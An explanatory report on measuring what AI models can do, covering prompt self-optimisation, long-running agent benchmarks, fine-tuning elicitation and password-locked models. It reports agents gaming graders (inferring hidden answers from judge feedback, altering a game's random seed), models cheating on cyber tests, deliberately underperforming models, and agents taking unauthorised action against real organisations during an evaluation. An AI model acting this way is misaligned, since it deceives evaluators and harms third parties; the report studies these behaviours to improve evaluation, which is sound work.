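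A model's software scaffold can also use rewards to select what goes in the prompt, even if the rewards themselves have little effect on the model. In the programming tests, prompts filled with the highest-scoring attempts worked better than prompts filled with the lowest-scoring ones. A product with such a scaffold could therefore improve through rewards even if its model could not.

### Earlier trouble with exploration

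A learner that mostly copies will do badly when the best option is one it has hardly tried. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested this with a game that has five buttons. One button pays out 60% of the time and the other four 40%, and the player doesn't know which is which. Suppose a player presses each button once and from then on always picks the one with the highest average so far. If the best button fails on its only press and at least one other pays, the player will never press the best one again. The probability of this is

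> 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.35

GPT-4 with a basic prompt often got stuck in a similar way. In more than 60% of runs, it eventually stopped pressing the best button altogether. The researchers also tried GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with dozens of combinations of prompt and settings. Only one combination explored well. It used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a chain of thought and a summary of each button's results calculated by outside software, and it failed without the summary.

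These models are long out of date, so their scores can't show how a current model would play. But exploration is still a research problem. *Semantic Bandits*, a 2026 paper, finds that semantic priors, or expectations that come from the meanings of words, bias exploration in context.

### Notes and self-edited prompts

A written note can describe what to change, which a score of 2 out of 10 doesn't. In *Reflexion* (2023), a model turned the feedback on each attempt into a short written reflection, which the software added to the context for the next attempt. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated environment, this method beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points after 12 rounds.

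Later methods write advice for new problems as well as for another try at the same one. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple prompt and runs it on a few training problems. A language model reads the transcripts, the scores and any error messages, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those problems, it joins a pool of candidates. The program then picks another candidate to revise, favouring prompts that have the top score on many individual problems, even if their average is not the best.

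One prompt began as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's rewritten version was about a page long and included advice for cases where the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region. Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning that updated the weights reached 48.9 and needed up to 35 times as many attempts.

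*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, ACE, that instead keeps a playbook of many short notes. The model plays three roles: it attempts a task, draws lessons from the attempt and turns the lessons into new notes. Ordinary software then adds these notes to the playbook. ACE beat strong baselines by an average of 10.6% on tasks for AI agents.

ACE adds notes one at a time because rewriting all of them at once can destroy them. In a test of an older method, the model condensed 18,282 tokens of notes to 122 in one step. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes.

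A broader comparison in November 2026 was less encouraging. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, tested GEPA, ACE and a third method on five benchmarks with three models of about 8 billion weights. For each of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, they compared the best of the three methods with the better of two simple baselines, a plain step-by-step prompt and a prompt with three worked examples. The best method won by more than one point in seven cases, and the improvement was statistically significant in five. This comparison favors the three methods, since a user would have to know in advance which one would do best. The gains were still inconsistent at 235 billion weights.

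The results also conflict with earlier ones. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to raise Qwen3-8B's score by 20 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. In the new comparison, GEPA lowered that model's score on HotpotQA by 1.5 points. The set-ups differed, because Agrawal and colleagues were improving a system that searches for documents in several steps, which may leave more for a better prompt to fix.

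Some notes raised scores without doing much to improve the model's reasoning. On HotpotQA, a Ministral model often gave the right answer inside a long reply that the automatic scoring rejected, and its replies became brief with the notes. When another model extracted the final answers, the gains shrank substantially. Notes also helped more when a model's failures were similar. In one benchmark, the model repeatedly has to find which name comes between two others in a list, and there the best method beat the better baseline by almost 13 points with a Gemma model. A single piece of advice can fix many similar failures, but it is much harder to write one that covers varied mistakes.

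### Prompts that no person would write

The definition of a prompt-reachable capability covers every prompt up to n tokens, whoever wrote it. Evaluators mostly try prompts that a person would think of, but a system that writes its own notes will soon be running on different ones. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes agents that revise even the procedure for writing the context, and the resulting contexts range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. Hardly anyone would write 86,000 tokens of advice for one job. An evaluator who tries only a few paragraphs of instructions could miss abilities that such a context brings out.

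Unusual prompts can also make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal, so that it searched for a prompt that lowered scores while still stating the task correctly. It found one that mixed the instructions with trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number. A person is unlikely to write this prompt by accident, but a specification that covers only sensible human prompts would not reveal this failure.

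If a system keeps notes, its specification should state what they contained during the test. A score measured with empty notes describes the system on its first day. After a month, or even one day-long run, the same weights may do better because the notes are good, or worse because the notes were rewritten badly. A developer can avoid this by freezing the notes before release and testing the system with them, since frozen notes are just a long prompt. If the notes keep changing, an old score may no longer hold, even if the model's version number is the same.

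The budget also has to include the attempts and rewards that went into the notes, because rewards can reveal answers. On a question with four choices, a model that learns after each guess whether it was right needs at most three guesses to know the answer, even if it understands nothing about the subject. The evaluator should therefore stop the rewards, freeze the notes and switch to fresh problems before measuring what the model has learned. In the November comparison, ACE raised Qwen3-8B's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, by more than 20 points on the problems used to select the notes, but by 0.6 points on fresh problems.

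## Do AI agents improve over many hours on an unfamiliar task?

An AI agent is a model whose scaffold lets it act over many steps without supervision, and some agents can now work on a single job for days. If an agent gets better as it works, an evaluator can't tell from its first hour what it will be able to do by the next morning. Several benchmarks try to measure this kind of improvement, and in July 2026 two of them seemed to contradict each other. Agents kept improving for 12 hours on EdgeBench, but on EBR-bench they got no better after playing the same board game 30 times.

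### Twelve hours with feedback

The first of these benchmarks, *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Chinese company ByteDance and has 134 tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific research, formal mathematics and games. On the tasks for which ByteDance recorded human effort, experts took 57.2 hours on average. According to ByteDance Seed's announcement (2026), its experts built more than 90% of the tasks from scratch, so a model is less likely to know the answers from training.

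The agent works in a sealed software environment, where it can run its own tests. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which applies hidden tests and returns a score, error messages or other feedback. Zhu and colleagues gave each of five models three 12-hour runs at each task. They recorded the best score so far at each moment, so the score curves can't fall.

Averaged over all the tasks, the curves closely follow this formula:

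> S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here t is the time in hours and Smax is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The curve reaches half of that ceiling at tmid, and a larger β makes the rise more abrupt. For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted values are Smax = 0.55, tmid = 0.8 and β = 0.93, which give

> S(2) = 0.55 / (1 + 0.4^0.93) ≈ 0.39
>
> S(12) = 0.55 / (1 + 0.067^0.93) ≈ 0.51

The measured scores were 39.0 and 51.3 out of 100. If the curve continued the same way, another 12 hours would add only about two points.

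| Model | Score at 2 hours | Score at 12 hours | Fitted ceiling | Hours to half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 55 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 60 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 52 | 1.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 63 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 34 | 0.9 |

The ceiling doesn't mark the limit of what a model can do, so a specification can't use it as one. GLM-5.1 has the highest ceiling but the second-lowest score. On its fitted curve, it would need more than two weeks to reach 55, but the longest runs in the study lasted 72 hours. Zhu and colleagues warn that the ceiling, which they call Smax, is not necessarily an absolute upper bound. Three other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points against 0.39, and different formulas can level off at different heights.

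The formula is more useful for predicting a few hours ahead. When fitted to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12-hour curve to within about a point. But it works only for averages. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for hours and then suddenly break through, so a user can't use the formula to predict whether her own job is about to succeed.

In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 while trying to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detected. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. After about four hours, the judge's feedback showed that the weakest part of the agent's work was the motion of the two black holes. The agent then concentrated on their masses, and its score for that part rose from 64.2 to 89.0 within an hour, over 17 submissions.

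### Searching and learning

A best-so-far score can rise even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose every attempt gets a random score between 0 and 60, with all values equally likely. One attempt will average 30, but the best of six will average 60 × 6/7, or about 51.

To rule out this explanation, Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. It either worked continuously or made six separate two-hour attempts, with everything deleted between attempts and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1, so repeated luck doesn't explain all of the improvement.

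The continuous agent's advantage may still not all come from learning, because it kept its files as well as its experience. An agent that can build on its unfinished work will get further than one that has to start over, even if neither learns anything. A test in which the agent kept its notes but lost its unfinished work would better separate learning from the benefit of keeping earlier work.

An agent can also learn about the judge instead of the task. While ByteDance was developing the benchmark, one agent had to predict how a fluid flows past a cylinder. The judge reported the error on each case, and over more than 400 submissions the agent used those errors to work out the hidden answers. It then submitted a table of those answers and scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. In the dungeon game NetHack, another agent removed a fixed random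 seed so that its results would vary more. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484. ByteDance revised or excluded the affected tasks.

Zhu and colleagues also compared models released at different times, using 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about equally badly. In the first two hours, GPT-5.5 improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had released 221 days earlier. Across the leading models, this gain doubled roughly every three months. Choosing tasks with similar first scores reduces the influence of prior skill but can't remove it, because even when two programmers both fail their first test on an unfamiliar system, the better one will usually fix the problem faster.

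### The same board game, thirty times

EBR-bench uses Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. According to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the research group behind the benchmark chose the game because models were unlikely to know it from training and because it needs both strategy and careful play. The part the benchmark uses takes a person two to four hours to play.

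The agents received the rulebook, a card database and a map. They were told that only the last fifth of their games would count, and were encouraged to take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played 30 games. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert human player's 20 objectives.

In Earthborne Rangers, creatures and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Throughout, the agents made the basic mistake of losing too many cards this way. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for someone playing at random. The agents also tried few kinds of deck, although the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. GPT-4 had similar trouble with the five buttons, settling on one before properly trying the others.

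Epoch AI also gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were not the agents' only problem. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. The newest models outscored models from a year before, but Epoch AI found that this was because they started with higher scores.

### GPT-6 Astra and the card

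OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better. In *EBR-bench update*, published on October 7, 2026, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen report that the model reached a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. The best human tester had also realised the card's full potential, but earlier models had used it without doing so.

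Epoch AI accepts that the approach was legitimate, but has banned the card because it wants to measure more than whether a model finds one trick. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card.

The perfect scores don't establish that Astra learned from playing. In the current version of the test, an agent plays ten games and only the better of the last two counts. Astra would get the same final score whether it worked out the trick over the eight practice games or recognised the card's power when it first read the database.

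To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know how well the agent plays without practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a learning score, which is the best result from the last two games of a longer run minus the best result from a run of only two games, where the agent has to score as high as it can immediately. An agent that goes from 8 without practice to 13 with it has a learning score of 5, while one that goes from 20 to 21 has a learning score of only 1, although it is a much stronger player.

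At the end of July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two to three. The July finding was therefore right about the models available then, but it no longer describes the best ones.

These gains also depend on how the software manages memory. When an agent's context fills up, the scaffold replaces older text with a summary, which is called compaction. Compacting earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by about two and a half objectives. A memory setting can therefore affect the score as much as eight practice games. In an outside audit, Generality Labs found that agents often left contradictions in their notes, and suggested making them reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch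 AI declined because it wants to measure whether agents do this unprompted, but it acknowledges that the benchmark probably doesn't show the most that agents could learn.

### Learning a game in few moves

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Reports have credited GPT-6 Astra with 62.7%, 98.6% and 99.9% on this benchmark, and all three figures are correct. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds, or "harnesses", and several levels of reasoning effort:

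| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort level. This suggests that Astra could usually work out the games, but that under the Standard harness it lost too much of what it had worked out.

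OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote attached only to Astra's score, Astra ran with changed settings, so the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% seems to combine a better model with a better scaffold. If Sol's score came from the Standard harness, it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times as high.

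The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes two Stanford researchers who criticise companies for re-running evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. OpenAI has said that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points due to noise, but noise can't explain a 37-point gap. Still, the higher score is relevant to the many customers who will use Astra with its reasoning preserved. Scaffolds can matter as much for other models. Karten, Zhang and Thomas report in *Prime Agent* (2026) that Opus 5 scored 95.5% with their own scaffold, though possibly on a different selection of games.

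ARC-AGI-3 also measures action efficiency, which is how few actions a player needs to complete a level. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's human baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Since the players aren't given the rules, this is good evidence that Astra can learn from very little experience of a game. But the measure counts only moves. Astra can reason for any length of time between them, and that test cost $17,332 to run.

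Astra also starts these games with a great deal of skill. In a separate test where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. It had to learn the guards' behaviour by playing, but it could already write a program to find routes.

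Agents may also fail to apply what they learn on some games to others. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) describes a study in which language models improved scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3. The scaffolds did better on the games used to develop them. On unfamiliar games the average gain was 2.80 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.44 to 7.35, so there may have been no gain.

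### Gains from related tasks

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether working on earlier tasks helps a system with later ones. It has 301 tasks in six sequences, including 120 hands of poker against an opponent with exploitable habits and 19 problems in one codebase. Each system goes through a sequence once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped before every task. Its gain is the difference between the two results.

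All 12 systems on the leaderboard have a positive average gain, but the ranking by gain differs from the ranking by overall score. GPT-5.4 with Mem0, a memory tool, has a gain of 0.224 and an overall score of 0.148. The leaderboard's plain in-context learning version of GPT-5.4 has a smaller gain but a higher score, both 0.189. Mem0's gain is larger because that system did worse without its memory. GPT-5.4 with ACE, the method that keeps a playbook of short notes, gained only 0.077. In late November 2026 the newest model on the leaderboard was Claude Opus 4.7, so these figures don't measure the strongest current models.

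### Why the benchmarks disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what an agent is allowed to keep and what its score is compared with.

| Benchmark | What the agent keeps | What the result compares |
|---|---|---|
| EdgeBench | Files, notes and feedback from the same task | The best result so far at different times |
| EBR-bench | Notes and summaries from earlier games | Long runs with two-game runs, for the learning score |
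| ARC-AGI-3 | Notes, or notes and reasoning, from the same game | The agent's number of actions with people's |
| Continual Learning Bench | Memory of earlier, related tasks | The same system with and without its memory |

An EdgeBench agent can make progress by search alone. If one of a hundred changes makes its program faster, it keeps that change, and the program stays faster even if the agent never understands why. In Earthborne Rangers, each game starts from the beginning, so even a brilliant game can improve the next one only through what the agent remembered or wrote down.

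The feedback differs too. The gravitational-wave agent received a score for each part of its work more than 200 times. An Earthborne Rangers agent plays ten games, each with hundreds of decisions and some luck, so it is hard to know which decision was responsible for a bad result. The ARC-AGI-3 games contain no luck. If a button rotates a block once, it will do so again in the same situation, and a single observation can be enough to establish a rule. (None of this shows how much agents rely on the scores themselves. A version of EdgeBench with false rewards, like those Kwon and colleagues used, would help to find out.)

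Prior skill can hide an agent's learning or be mistaken for it. A model that almost wins its first game has little room to improve, while one that starts badly can gain a lot from a few obvious lessons. EdgeBench's final scores combine the model's initial skill, what it found by searching, and what it learned along the way. The scores predict reasonably well how much work an agent will get done in 12 hours, but they are a poor guide to whether it will do the next job better.

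### Abilities acquired after release

Epoch AI points out that if an AI system can learn on the job, it is harder to tell before release whether it has dangerous capabilities, since it could acquire them later. Suppose a developer decides that any model scoring at least 45 on a set of hazardous tasks needs extra safeguards, and a new model improves on those tasks at the same rate as Opus 4.8 does on EdgeBench. The model scores 39.0 after two hours, so the developer releases it without the safeguards, even though it would have scored 45.7 after four hours.

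Longer tests help, but they are expensive. Even ByteDance could run only two models for 72 hours, on 18 of its 134 tasks. Extrapolating from shorter runs is risky because a single discovery can matter more than steady improvement, as it did with Astra's card. If an agent records such a discovery in its notes, later agents that read them can start with it.

A developer can reduce the problem by restricting the product. If the software stops each job after 12 hours and then deletes the agent's notes and files, a 12-hour test gives the agent as much time to learn as any customer can. Without such limits, some customers will eventually have agents with far more experience than any the developer tested.

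## Can fine-tuning and determined prompting show what a model cannot do?

An evaluator can't try every prompt, but she can train the model on the very task she is worried about. Suppose a developer wants to know whether customers could get its model to break into a company's network. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on hacking exercises, gives the copy good tools and the best prompts it can find, and the copy still fails. The developer might then reason as follows:

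1. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which gives more control over its behaviour than changing its prompt.
2. If some prompt could get the model to do the task, strong fine-tuning should therefore be able to as well.
3. Strong fine-tuning failed, and so did determined prompting.
4. So the prompts that customers use will very probably fail too.

If this works, a few training runs can replace a search through 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, and a specification can include claims about what the model can't do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues note in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) that major AI companies planned to use fine-tuning in their tests for dangerous capabilities.

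The argument can only give an upper limit on what prompting can get a model to do. A copy of the model that succeeds after training on thousands of examples may have learned the skill from them, so its success doesn't show that any prompt would have worked on the original model.

### What a prompt can't change

The first premise has some support from theory. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studies prefixes, which are strings of vectors that a program optimises and inserts before the user's text in every layer of a transformer. Most prefixes match no possible text, but every ordinary prompt has an equivalent prefix, so no prompt can do something that prefixes can't.

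A prefix can draw some of an attention head's attention away from the user's words. The head then splits the rest among those words in the same proportions as before:

> new share of a word = old share × (1 − share taken by the prefix)

Suppose an attention head gives 60% of its attention to "salad", 30% to "tomato" and 10% to "the". If a prefix takes half of the attention, the words get 30%, 15% and 5%. "Salad" still gets twice as much as "tomato", and no prefix can change that ratio. Fine-tuning can, because it alters the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

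Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order and then tried to make it sort in descending order. Fine-tuning succeeded, but a prefix failed because the network's attention head still attended to the smallest numbers first. Given 2, 6, 0, 1, 4, 6, 3, 0, 1, 2, the network with the prefix began its answer 0, 0, 0, 1, 3. A prefix has far fewer adjustable parameters than a whole network, but that doesn't fully explain its failures, because fine-tuning could learn a new task even when it adjusted no more parameters than the prefix had.

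*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives a Bayesian account that treats a prompt as evidence that shifts a trained network's expectations. It similarly concludes that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights. For example, the network that had memorised the slopes 1 and 5 could add slope 2 only through further training.

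Neither result proves the premise for a real language model. The attention equation holds only while the vectors for the user's words stay the same, as they do in the first layer. In later layers, the prefix has altered those vectors, so heads may divide their attention differently. A prompt with several worked examples can also affect different questions differently, because a head may copy from whichever example is most like the question.

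An earlier abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than fine-tuning, but the April 2024 revision softened this to "potentially less expressive". In a follow-up, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) argue that a prefix can make some pretrained transformers approximate any function in a broad class. As with the universality theorems, this requires suitable weights.

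### When the prompt does better

An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can in principle do at least as well as one who can only prompt it, because she can also leave the weights unchanged and write a prompt. But she can't try every possible setting of billions of weights. She runs one training program on the data she has, and the resulting model may perform worse than the original would with a good prompt.

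Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found cases where this happens. They taught Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts by fine-tuning or by putting them in its prompt. One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training sentences about the celebrities in the test always gave the name first. The test gave the description and scored the right name against three wrong ones.

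With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model chose the right name nearly every time. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset, it was almost never right, which is worse than guessing. It always chose names that had followed a description in its training data, whatever the question was. An evaluator who relied on this kind of fine-tuning would have put the upper limit of the model's accuracy near zero on a task it could do almost perfectly with the dataset in its prompt.

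Prompting had a smaller advantage on other datasets. The advantage was still noticeable when the model had to reverse nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and larger when it had to draw conclusions from pairs of statements. With a bigger set of invented facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the set supported them. Both methods did poorly on categories about which the model had learned only one fact.

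Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a model read the training data in its prompt and write out reversals and other inferences, which they added to the data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as prompting on the celebrities, and in many cases better on the larger set of facts. So the second premise can be made to hold here, but doing so uses in-context learning to produce the training data. The evaluator also has to think of the right kind of inference, since the instructions for writing the extra sentences included examples of reversals.

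A customer's prompt can also contain information that the evaluator's training data lacked, like the documents that GPT-5.1 needed for CL-bench. An evaluator who fine-tuned a model on general exercises and then tested it with an empty prompt would learn little about what it can do for someone who pastes in a manual. The evaluator has to give both the original model and the fine-tuned copy the kind of material users could supply.

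### Hiding an ability in order to look for it

The elicitation gap is usually impossible to measure because nobody knows the best score the model could have achieved. Greenblatt and colleagues got round this by training models to hide abilities. The models learned to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. For example, a coding model with 7 billion weights learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password, and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

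| What the evaluator can use for fine-tuning | How much of the hidden ability returned |
|---|---|
| Good answers to coding or mathematics problems | Most of it, often after a single example |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
| Answers from a mediocre model | Some of it, but often far from all |
| Only a right-or-wrong score, on coding problems | Most of it |
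| Only a right-or-wrong score, on mathematics problems that the locked model almost never solves | Much less |

Training on examples from one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

The last row of the table shows how a search can fail. In one method, the model writes 640 answers, the software trains it on the best 64, and the cycle repeats 50 times. If one answer in a thousand is correct, a batch of 640 has a 47% chance of containing at least one correct answer. At one in 100,000, the chance is 0.6%. With so few correct answers, the training has almost nothing to reinforce, however much hidden ability the model has.

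Evaluators face this difficulty whenever a model might be better than anyone who could write examples for it. Using an older model's answers does not solve the problem. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result with mediocre examples weakens the conclusions from one of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

These models were small, and the locks were artificial. When the researchers trained tiny transformers with a lock from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as many examples as when the lock was added later. A naturally hidden ability might also be harder to find because the model's answers could depend on its prompt in more complicated ways than on one password. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a natural case in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.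 If a model underperforms on purpose during a test, its failure sets no upper limit on its ability unless the training has overridden whatever made it hold back.

A model can also have an ability before ordinary prompts can bring it out, even when nobody has deliberately hidden it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then requested small blue ones. At first the generators drew something closer to one of the familiar kinds. The researchers could get small blue circles by altering vectors inside the network well before the ordinary request worked, which took further training.

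A test that used only ordinary requests would have correctly shown that those requests failed, but it would have been a poor guide to what the model could do after a little more training. That matters if the developer plans to update the model or lets customers fine-tune it. Park and colleagues suggest that large generative models have abilities hidden in the same way. Their main evidence comes from 32-by-32-pixel images with two or three properties to combine, so this remains a hypothesis for language models.

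### OpenAI's worst-case test

Anyone can download and fine-tune an open-weight model, so its score after fine-tuning measures part of what users can get from it, as well as estimating what prompts might do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before the company released it. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

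The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly 0% without harming its general abilities. To improve its biology skills, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist datasets. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data to address that weakness.

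For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every version of the model scored 0% unless it received hints. The researchers also tried training it on a stronger model's successful attempts and letting it choose the best of several possible next actions. None of the extra methods added more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that an attacker who kept retrying would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

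These results can't be combined into one figure for the elicitation gap, because a margin that is generous for one subject may be far too small for another. In biology, the gap between the released model and the fine-tuned one was large, mainly because of refusals and the browser. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused, and browsing found helpful information only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

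Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining, so an attacker who did might gain more. In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute added some evidence on this last point, reporting that filtering the pretraining data of open-weight protein models was effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

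OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, its stronger model at the time, and with other open models, and concluded that the release added little risk. This is a sensible way to decide whether to release a model, because an attacker gains little from a model that is no better than what he already has. But the comparison soon goes out of date. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. By the summer of 2026, it measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for two recent open models.

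### Tools that the fine-tuned copy never had

The argument from fine-tuning compares training a model's weights with prompting it, and leaves out the rest of a product, such as a code interpreter. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that unlocking a model by fine-tuning doesn't estimate how much it would gain from tools or a scaffold. A customer with better software than the evaluator used could therefore get the model to do something the evaluator had concluded it couldn't.

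A new scaffold may also arrive after the test, and its effect is hard to predict. Zhong and colleagues' scaffold raised GPT-5.1's score on CL-bench by less than six points, while a change of scaffold raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points at maximum effort. Being able to choose among several next actions hardly helped gpt-oss. An evaluator could add a safety margin to her result, but she couldn't tell from these figures how large to make it.

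Letting an agent use more compute with the same scaffold can have a similar effect. Standard tests cap how much compute an agent may use, and in mid-2026 AISI found that raising the caps changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and how fast the leading models appear to improve. A low cap may hide a newer model's advantage because every agent has to stop before the hard part of a task.

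### What a serious attempt involves

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains the purpose of this work as finding the full range of what people can use a model to achieve, so that evaluators don't underestimate it. Taken together, the institute's practice and the experiments above suggest a procedure along these lines:

1. Define the task, the success rate that would count as a capability, and the largest budget that a realistic user could have. Set some instances aside for the final test.
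2. Switch off outside filters, and train away refusals where possible.
3. Supply the tools, documents and internet access that users could have, and try more than one scaffold.
4. Improve the prompts on practice instances. Read the records of failed attempts to find out whether the model lacked the skill or tripped over the test software.
5. Fine-tune a copy on the best examples available, including reversals and other inferences from them. If nobody can write good examples, use rewards, and check that the model succeeds often enough to learn from them.
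6. Try the same methods on a similar model with an ability hidden behind a password. If they can't recover an ability that is known to be there, their failure on the real model means little.
7. Increase the number of tokens and attempts until the score stops rising or the budget runs out.
8. Run the final test on the fresh instances with both the original model and the fine-tuned copy, and publish the settings along with the result.

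The fourth step also matters when a model succeeds. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that passes by finding the answer file hasn't shown that it can break into a network, and an evaluator who looks only at the score won't notice that it cheated.

Testing a model at full strength carries risks. During a routine AISI cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model provider's cyber filters to see the models' maximum capability. It describes this as common practice, but has since tightened the security of its tests. An evaluator who keeps a model offline for safety may therefore have to accept a less convincing upper limit on what the model can do.

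The number of final runs matters too. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten independent runs in a row, so ten failures can't rule out a 25% success rate with 95% confidence. Someone who made 20 independent attempts with that model would have a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once. Missing a 25% success rate is a small concern for a translation service, where one success in four is useless, but a serious one for hacking, where a single success may be enough.

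How far a model gets before it fails is also informative. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, according to AISI. A pass-or-fail test records the same result for a model that gets halfway and one that can't take the first step, even though the model that gets halfway is much more likely to succeed with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

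### One model and one budget

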